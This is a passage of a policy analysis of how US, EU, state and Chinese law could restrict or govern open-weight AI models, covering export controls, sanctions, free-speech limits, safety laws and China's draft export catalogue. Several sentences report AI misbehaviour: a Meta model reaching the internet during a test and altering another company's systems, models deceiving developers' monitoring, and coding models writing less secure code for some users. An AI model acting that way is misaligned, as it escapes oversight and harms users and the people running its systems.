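Suppliers anywhere in the world need a licence to provide items covered by US export regulations to a company on the Entity List, and the Commerce Department often refuses it. In 2025 a committee of several departments approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list, according to a Reuters report summarised in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By June 2026 the administration had still not listed them, because it was wary of increasing tensions with Beijing. A State Department official had earlier accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations.

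Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy chips and software, but Americans could still use its models. The list restricts what people send to a company, but doesn't stop them from downloading its models or paying it. Listed companies can also still publish models, as Z.ai did when it released GLM-5.3 while on the list. An American engineer might need a licence to send Z.ai unpublished code to improve the model, but would not need one to post the same code publicly.

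### Sanctions and supply-chain powers

Sanctions go further. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency, freeze a foreign company's property and prohibit Americans from almost all dealings with it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was probably threatening such sanctions in July. A law on trade-secret theft that took effect in 2023 offers another route, but it would fit distillation badly because an American laboratory that sells its model's answers can't easily call them secret.

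Sanctions on a developer would affect some models with restrictive licences more than models that anyone may use for any purpose. A company that uses DeepSeek's R1 under the MIT licence never has to contact DeepSeek or pay it. But a large hosting company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, and sanctions on Moonshot would make that agreement illegal.

Since 1988 the emergency powers act has barred the president from using its powers to regulate imports or exports of "information or informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. The law is unsettled on whether the exception protects weights. They are information in the ordinary sense, but a court might see a model as a tool rather than something like a book.

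Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, provides the power best suited to restricting private use of Chinese models. It lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, including China, if the transactions pose an unacceptable security risk. A transaction can include installing or using the technology, so the department can restrict American customers as well as imports.

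Commerce used this power in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and soon afterwards from updating it. Existing users could legally keep the program, but antivirus software becomes useless fairly quickly without updates. A language model keeps working without them, so a similar ban would barely affect existing users. To stop them, Commerce would have to ban using the model. It would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model, and it might have to show that a foreign company still has a legal interest in files it has given away. The order rests largely on the emergency powers act, so the exception for informational materials could apply here too.

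### Government purchases and hosting companies

The government has the most freedom over its own purchases, because it doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous to everyone and no supplier has a right to a federal contract. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems, and the October order by the Department of Homeland Security did the same for civilian agencies. These measures bind agencies and sometimes their contractors, but they fail when a Chinese model is hidden inside another product and suppliers don't have to disclose it.

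In June 2025, Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced a broader ban, the No Adversarial AI Act. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters sponsored the Senate version. The bill would list AI systems from foreign adversaries and bar federal agencies from using them, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The chairmen of the two House committees were still recommending a ban on government use in November 2026, which suggests that Congress had not passed the bill.

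No proposal aimed specifically at hosting companies has got as far. The idea that the White House considered in 2025, which would have made American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches, never became an order. Two Senate bills would affect hosts less directly:

- Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act*, from January 2025, would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. It would probably make hosting a newly imported Chinese model illegal. It isn't law, and American companies still rent out Chinese models openly.
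- Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over the harm they cause. It is mainly about developers, but a company that substantially changed or misused a model could also be liable.

Any bill that this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

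Liability would give hosting companies a reason to examine the models they offer, even without a ban. But a host can't rule out a hidden backdoor, so it might drop all Chinese models, including harmless ones, to avoid being sued.

### A case with three companies

Suppose a start-up in Texas downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and fine-tunes it to check loan documents. It keeps the altered weights secret and sends them to a Dutch hosting company, which runs the model on Nvidia chips. A bank in Ohio pays the start-up to use the model. The table shows whom each American legal tool could reach.

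| Instrument | Start-up in Texas | Host in the Netherlands | Bank in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on weights | Sending the altered weights abroad is an export, but no category now lists them | Little effect under current rules | No, it only receives answers |
| November chip rule | Could matter if it trained or supplied models for a Chinese company | Yes, if it provides enough computing power to Chinese companies | No |
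| Moonshot on the Entity List | Only if it sends covered items to Moonshot | Only if it sends covered items to Moonshot | No |
| Sanctions on Moonshot | Yes, if it has to deal with Moonshot | Indirectly, through its American customers and banks | Only if it deals with Moonshot |
| Supply-chain order against Kimi | Yes | Only for services to Americans | Yes |
| Ban on federal purchases | Only for federal work | Only for federal work | Only for federal work |

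Kimi's original weights are exempt from the export category because they are public, but an American start-up's unpublished version is not, even if the only difference is that it answers mortgage questions better. A control on unpublished weights could therefore have the odd effect of burdening a harmless American adaptation while leaving the original unrestricted.

The supply-chain order is the only tool in the table that clearly reaches both American companies while they do ordinary commercial work. But the bank might break it without knowing, because the product carries the start-up's name and is probably too small to trigger Moonshot's naming requirement. The simplest remedy would be to require the start-up to tell its customers which model it used. Bank supervisors already expect banks to manage risks from their suppliers, so they could ask for this information without new power over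 weights.

The Dutch company is the hardest for the US government to reach. The government could tell Americans not to buy from the company, or restrict the chips the company uses, but it can't forbid a Dutch firm to rent a Chinese model to a German customer merely because American officials distrust the model.

### Are weights speech?

An American developer or repository could challenge some of these restrictions under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software.

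Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but government rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The panel struck down the licence requirement because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate review by a court. But the appeals court withdrew the decision so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they decided it. Lawyers still cite the panel's reasoning, but it doesn't bind any court.

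Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It also said that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, so the government may regulate those functions if the rule serves a substantial interest and doesn't restrict more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met this standard.

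Weights resemble source code in that researchers publish them to share their results and others study them to learn how models work. The courts in *Bernstein* and *Junger* rejected the idea that code loses First Amendment protection simply because a computer can run it. A ban on posting weights would also stop people from passing on information they lawfully have.

The counterargument is that nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and learn what their author thinks, as people can with source code. Training sets the numbers, and no person chooses them individually. The *Bernstein* panel explicitly left open whether its reasoning covered object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and weights are probably even harder to read. A restriction on weights would also leave much of the scientific exchange intact, because a developer could still publish a paper explaining its methods.

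Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible advice, since a government that guessed wrong could lose the whole system in court. The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Applied to weights, they would mean roughly the following:

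- Officials decide within a short, fixed time, using clear criteria such as a measured ability to help with biological weapons.
- If they refuse permission, they must go to court promptly and prove their case.
- The developer gets a quick ruling from a judge.

The June order had hardly any of these features. It came in a private letter, and Anthropic had to stop before it could negotiate. The 2018 export control act also exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review law, so a licensing system for weights would be safer under a new statute.

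The government's reason for a restriction also matters. Courts are much more hostile to rules aimed at ideas, such as a ban on Chinese models because they repeat Communist Party narratives, than to rules aimed at what models do, such as helping people make viruses. Moonshot may have no First Amendment rights in China, but Americans have a right to receive foreign publications. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda.

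In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. Supporters of restrictions can cite that decision, but the Court relied on the danger that China could collect data on millions of Americans. That reasoning would justify a rule against DeepSeek's own app much better than a rule against weights on a private server, which send no data to China.

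### Stopping business use but not downloads

The government could forbid companies to use Chinese models in their products or operations without restricting downloads, so researchers could still study the weights. This is legally more promising than a ban on publication because it would regulate commercial conduct, which would make it easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge. The Commerce Department already has a power that covers the use of foreign technology, but it would have to overcome the exception for informational materials or get a new statute.

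A ban on business use is also fairly realistic, at least for large companies. A bank has auditors, regulators and contracts in which its suppliers promise to obey the law, and few banks would risk a penalty to save money on tokens. A small software company that runs Kimi on its own server would be much harder to catch, and it could rename the model before selling its product. An inspector with access to the files might compare the product's weights with Kimi's, since light fine-tuning leaves most of them nearly the same. The ban would therefore work best with a duty to keep records of where each model came from.

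## Rules that test or document models instead of banning them

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York let developers publish weights, but require the developer of a powerful model to assess its dangers, publish certain documents and report serious incidents. Most open models avoid the heavier duties because they fall below the thresholds or qualify for an exemption. The duties matter more for the most advanced models, because a European requirement to reduce risk could in practice stop a release.

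### The European exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, including free models that people in Europe can download from a repository.

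A developer that uses a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or the information for other companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The summary is probably the more awkward requirement, since most open developers disclose little about their data.

Many models that people call open don't qualify for the exemption. For a model to qualify, its licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute it, and the developer must publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that allow only research or that require large users to get separate permission. DeepSeek R1's MIT licence meets this standard. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence probably doesn't, because it requires large hosting companies to have an agreement with Moonshot.

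The exemption also ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that is similarly capable. Whether the model is open or closed, its developer must then also test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

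A common estimate of training computation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion weights per token, so it would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 40 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 400 trillion. The estimate leaves out later training by trial and error. Even so, a developer can keep a very large model below a threshold by having it use only a small share of its weights for each token.

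On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An order to withdraw an open model would work best against a company with customers in Europe, because the company could stop selling access there. Existing copies of the model would still run.

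There is some evidence that European regulation has made one developer less open. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withheld its usual rights from individuals and companies based in the EU. But Meta's complaints about Europe had mostly concerned privacy law, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models hadn't yet taken effect. Mistral, which has more to lose in Europe, reportedly committed to the EU's voluntary code of practice, as Özcan and colleagues note.

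### What California and New York require

The American state laws have a higher threshold and require less. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

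The two laws share most of their wording. California's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. Publishing weights meets this definition, and neither law exempts open models.

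| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the strictest duties | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments at release | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
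| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Published weights | Partial exemption below the threshold, none above it | No exemption | No exemption |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
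| Source | Text of the Act | AGORA, except the fine | New York State Senate |

Neither state sets a level of danger at which a developer must keep its weights private. A large developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. If Meta promised not to publish any model that could help a novice make a virus, publishing one would be illegal. A vaguer framework would leave a company more freedom, so developers that want to publish their weights have a reason to promise little.

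New York came closer to a real restriction. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law drops that rule. It also omits third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers still can't deploy a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it is more like a company registration than a licence.

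The New York law also applies to models "operating in whole or in part" in the state, which could include a copy of a Chinese model on a server in Manhattan. If the Chinese developer exceeded both thresholds, it would have to give New York the same documents as Meta does, though the state would probably struggle to collect a fine from it.

The California law requires little of smaller companies. A developer that exceeds the computation threshold but not the revenue threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its languages and intended uses. An ordinary model card is enough to meet the publication requirement. These rules could change, because the law acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may also become dangerous. By January 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's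 definitions.

### A developer above every threshold

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to publish the weights under the MIT licence. All three laws apply. The table shows which duties still have a practical effect once the weights are public.

| Duty | Before publication | After publication | Does it keep its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
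| Test the model and reduce its risks | The company can retrain the model or cancel the release | It can test further but can't change existing copies | Only before publication |
| Protect the weights from theft | It must keep outsiders away from the files | Anyone may have the files | No |
| Monitor use | It can watch everyone who tries the model | It sees only the customers of its own service | Mostly not |
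| Report incidents | It knows what happens in its own tests | It knows what others tell it | Partly |
| Withdraw the model | It can decide not to publish | It can close its own service but can't recall copies | Mostly not |

Testing has to do most of the work, and the company should include a version without refusals, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss.

If that version turns out to be dangerous, the company would have to publish something weaker or keep the weights private. Under the European duty to reduce systemic risks, it might have no lawful way to publish this model. In California and New York, whether it could publish the model would depend on what it had promised in its framework.

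These rules deliberately end the duty to protect a model's weights once the developer publishes them. The state laws apply the duty only to "unreleased" weights, and the European code applies it until the developer makes the weights public. The code also acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor the use of open models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on the model.

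Incident reporting is less useful for open models than it looks. The state laws list four kinds of critical incident. One is unauthorised access to the weights that leads to death or injury, but the MIT licence gives everyone permission. Another is a model deceiving its developer's monitoring, but most copies run without that monitoring. The other two are catastrophic harm and loss of control, which the developer has to report only after learning of them. If criminals used a renamed copy to attack a hospital, the developer might never find out. Both states also accept reports from the public, and may learn more about open models from those than from developers.

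People who modify a model mostly have no duties under these laws. Under the Commission's guidelines, they count as its new developer only if the modification took more than about a third of the original training computation. The California and New York laws seem to apply only to developers that themselves used more than 10²⁶ operations. Removing a model's refusals in ten minutes takes far less computation than either limit, so regulators would have to rely on ordinary criminal law.

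### The federal review of 2026

The voluntary federal review leaves out open models, according to three unnamed sources in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs several agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access before releasing the models to other trusted partners. The test doesn't cover biology, although much of the misuse argument against open weights concerns biological weapons.

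The order also says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence to publish or release a model. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to restrict two Anthropic models. A company might reasonably conclude that it would be unwise to refuse a voluntary review.

The exemption for open models may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state news agency, says an open model could face review later if its capabilities jumped.

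Outsiders couldn't check this because the White House still hadn't published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House gave large companies a preview but largely left out open-source developers, Stan writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). A start-up that wants to publish a strong model therefore can't tell how strong the model can be before it loses the exemption.

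On 24 November, the day after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, a White House official told Reuters that "strong support" for open weights was long-standing policy, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

A separate White House accord includes companies that publish weights. Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They could prevent accidents inside Meta or Nvidia, but they don't apply to copies of the weights held elsewhere.

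### Tests before publication

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that exempting open-weight models from the review makes no sense. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason for that decision to excuse 1.2 from the tests that 1.1 would face, and he is right, because a model can misbehave in the same way under either kind of release.

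Tests of open models should assume the safeguards are gone, because anyone can remove them. The tests would then measure what the model can do, which is also what a regulator most needs to know. This answers the usual objection that removable safeguards make testing pointless. MacCarthy instead replies that people can also remove closed models' safeguards through distillation or fine-tuning. That reply is weak because distillation produces a different and usually less capable model, and a closed developer can watch what its customers fine-tune.

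Models that fail the tests raise a more difficult objection. MacCarthy accepts that tests have little force unless the government bans dangerous models, and an American ban wouldn't bind a Chinese developer. He would enforce the ban through repositories and cloud companies, seek an agreement with China and make passing the tests a condition of access to the American market. He compares the ban to gun laws, which can improve public safety even though some criminals ignore them. The comparison supports having an imperfect ban, but less so when the threat is a few skilled attackers, who need only one copy of a model.

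Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules that penalise open weights would favour closed systems and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Heavy testing of every open release would have that effect, but a test with a high threshold would affect few open models. Independent results could also help the good ones, since buyers of any model would want to see them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that in CAISI's 2025 study, OpenAI's open gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. It also cites tests by the contractor Booz Allen in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the US government.

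Testing closed models can also help defenders prepare for later open models. The Manhattan Institute cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best Chinese open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If testers find a dangerous new skill in a closed model, defenders have roughly that long to repair vulnerable software before open models catch up. This warning is useful even if no government can stop the later release, though it helps much more with repairing software than with developing vaccines.

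Congress may return to the subject in 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting and let states keep stricter laws. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. For an open model, that power would be useful only if the developer had to notify the government and wait before publishing.

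### Staged release

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle way between publishing a model and keeping it closed. Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only verified researchers could download it. They compare this restricted access to dbGaP, an American database of genetic information, and UK Biobank, which give sensitive medical data to approved researchers under security rules. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment for running experiments without copying the weights.

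One dishonest or careless researcher can still leak the files, and the first Llama model did leak. A leak would also do more damage than the loss of one hospital's records, because everyone could then use the model. The sandbox best addresses this risk because its users never hold the weights, but they lose some of the benefits of open weights, including the freedom to run a model without depending on anyone else. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

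A developer can also stage a release by offering a model through its own service first and publishing the weights later. Moonshot waited 11 days between announcing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. A wait of several months would let the developer find problems while it still controlled every copy and warn defenders about new abilities. The developer would miss anything that attackers held back until the weights were published, and every month of delay would make the model less competitive. That disadvantage would be easier to accept if the wait applied only to models with a measured dangerous ability, and if Chinese developers waited too.

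### Open releases in exchange for an antitrust safe harbour

The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes to get more American open models by offering laboratories protection from antitrust claims. Leading laboratories want to cooperate against security threats and distillation, but they fear that sharing information with competitors could break antitrust law. To qualify for this safe harbour, a laboratory would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

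The laboratories seem to want this protection. Just Security reports that company lawyers can't confidently let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security, and that developers have complained about this for years. American start-ups would also gain from a schedule, because they could plan products around the next model.

The laboratories may find this condition too demanding, however. The institute itself says that few models would be suitable, since they must be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. If Chinese open models are four to seven months behind American ones, an American laboratory that published its models a year late would be offering a worse model than Kimi. To compete, it would have to give away a model about as good as the one it was selling half a year earlier. Many laboratories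 would probably prefer to go without the safe harbour, or ask for one without this condition. Lawfare has published proposals for antitrust protection based on the benefits of safety cooperation alone.

The best reply is that the public should get something in return for letting powerful competitors coordinate. Companies that share information about suspected distillation could also use it to shut out a smaller rival, and regular open releases would make up for some of the lost competition. The released model could be smaller than the flagship, as gpt-oss was, so the developer wouldn't have to give away its main product.

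A laboratory that didn't want to publish could also submit a model that was likely to fail the evaluation, then keep the weights private without losing its legal protection. Congress could prevent this by ending the protection unless the laboratory published a model of some minimum quality each year. But if every model of that quality failed the evaluation, the laboratory would lose its permission to cooperate on security just when models had become most dangerous. So the protection for work on urgent threats would have to continue even without a release.

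## China's draft export controls on its own models

In July 2026, while American officials debated limits on Chinese models, China's Commerce Ministry discussed its own limits with the companies that make them. On 16 October it proposed export controls on the weights of the largest and highest-ranked Chinese models. It also promised almost automatic permission for developers who publish their weights, so the effect of the controls depends largely on whether it keeps that promise.

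### Why Beijing supported open weights

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% as much as the United States and was two years behind. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, developers around the world improve the model and run it on their own hardware, which makes up for some of this difference.

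Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to a model when they have its files. Liang thinks Chinese chips are quickly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software most AI developers use to program its chips. But he said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and that Chinese factories can't make enough of them.

Free models give Beijing something to offer developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help poorer countries catch up in AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that use Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. This is plausible for technical standards but less so for norms, because a government that fine-tunes Qwen on its own servers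 can change the model's behaviour without asking Alibaba.

Chinese companies also publish weights because foreign customers distrust their online services. Z.ai kept its main model closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek published R1. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said in an interview that Americans "just don't accept your API".

Like their American counterparts, Chinese agencies, banks and armed forces value open weights because they can run a model offline and train it on classified material. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models does China little harm because few people have enough computing power to run one at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has enough, already has better models. This argument weakens as Chinese models improve and the hardware needed to run them gets cheaper.

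Support for open weights was never unanimous. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but not Qwen 3 Max. Chinese media reported in January 2026 that Alibaba's technical staff wanted to publish everything, while managers cared more about API revenue.

### The meetings of July 2026 and the idea of tiers

Reuters reported on 7 July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, as Cheung and Wang note. Officials at the meetings also suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the consultations covered training data and chip designs as well as models, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

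The Reuters report appeared nine days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so K3's success can't have prompted the meetings. The choice of companies suggests the ministry was worried about more than open weights. ByteDance doesn't publish its main models, but it could transfer their technology to a foreign partner or subsidiary.

Chinese legal scholars had already proposed regulating open models in tiers. Chen Bing of Nankai University described one scheme in May, at a round table organised by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal. Developers would only have to file a notice before publishing general-purpose technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would come under export controls. Developers would normally not publish core technology that bears on national security, or would publish it only within strict limits.

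Huang Li, another scholar, proposed a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make the components of a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. Western safety researchers make a similar argument. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the idea of tiers to a general audience. Moonshot nevertheless published K3's weights on 27 July.

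### What the October draft covers

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It first added AI technologies in August 2020, when the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the additions included speech recognition and personalised recommendations and could apply to ByteDance.

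The draft of 16 October 2026 would add 40 technologies to China's technology export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would prohibit exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Of the AI technologies, 6 would be prohibited and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis of the Chinese text by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

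The prohibited AI technologies include models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive data category, and software that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. They also include powerful AI agents for defence and core government systems. The licence requirement covers tools that find software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, and software for coordinating clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) also lists translation technology for China's minority languages above certain performance levels.

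The entry that matters most for open weights covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, important saved versions from training, the source code, the architecture and the methods that make training or running the model more efficient. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
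- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten.

The ranking test is the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the test refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms but doesn't name any. A model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide request volume, safety or training efficiency, and the list of measures is open-ended. Leaderboards often disagree, so dozens of models could be in the top ten of at least one. A Chinese model would need a licence even if it qualified only by ranking among the ten safest in the world.

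The tests are better suited to protecting valuable technology than to preventing misuse. ChinaTalk classifies the controls on frontier models as mainly about intellectual property, though it notes that Xi Jinping treats intellectual property as part of national security. Akin's list of the AI entries includes no rule like Huang's on biological weapons. A small model that could help a novice make a virus might therefore fall outside the controls if it was cheap to train, was unranked and used no sensitive data.

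### Whether "important data" is a separate ground

Press reports differ on which models the draft covers. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the restriction applies to models that were trained on "important data" and also meet the size or ranking test. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, gives the size and capability tests but no condition about data.

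If the rules required a licence only for models that were also trained on important data, Moonshot could publish a model of any size without one, as long as it kept such data out of the training text.

The Chinese text makes important data a separate ground for requiring a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exclusions from this ground. One covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The other covers models in which important data makes up at most 0.1% of the training data, if three other conditions are met: the data doesn't substantially improve research on core technology in its field, the developer takes the necessary security measures, and the model's outputs don't reproduce the data. A model that qualifies for either exclusion can still need a licence because of its size, computation or ranking, so those tests don't apply only to models trained on important data.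 Akin's English summary also lists the data ground separately.

A small model can therefore need a licence because of its training data, even if that data never leaves China. If officials count the share in tokens, a developer with 30 trillion tokens of training text could include up to 30 billion tokens of important data under the 0.1% exclusion. That is a lot of text, so the three other conditions may matter more than the percentage.

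### Which test applies first

The size and ranking tests will probably catch Chinese models long before the computation test does. By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, if a model uses 50 billion weights per token (N), reaching 10²⁶ operations takes

D = 10²⁶ / (6 × 5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 330 trillion. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to train V3, its model of December 2024, so this would take about 22 times as much text.

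The size test counts all of a model's weights, including those not used for most tokens. Many large Chinese models use only a small share of their weights for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion for each token. Its training would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about 175 trillion tokens, but it meets the size test regardless of how much text Alibaba trained it on.

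Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that the largest Chinese training runs use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk. They would have to grow fivefold to reach the threshold. This would take about 14 months if they grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate Andreessen Horowitz cited in 2024, but growth in China is likely to be slower because of a shortage of chips.

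The table applies the three tests to three models. DeepSeek has published all the figures needed for V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Its main training covered 14.8 trillion tokens, and therefore took about 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Model | 10²⁶ operations | 2 trillion parameters | World top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | No, by Epoch's estimates | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Yes, first on a leaderboard for web programming |
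| GLM-5.3 | No, by Epoch's estimates | No | Probably, for cyber skills |
| DeepSeek V3 | No, about 3% of the threshold | No, 0.67 trillion | Probably not any longer |

The clearest case is Kimi K3, which would need a licence under two of the tests if Moonshot were about to publish it for the first time. 人民网's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), a Chinese state-media report, called it the largest open model in the world when it came out.

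GLM-5.3 is harder to classify. ChinaTalk says no Z.ai model has more than 2 trillion parameters, so only the ranking test could apply. GLM-5.3 did well in A Security's test of vulnerability discovery, but officials might not accept a commercial test by an Israeli company as "mainstream". The draft's separate entry for vulnerability discovery tools might also cover some of the same technology.

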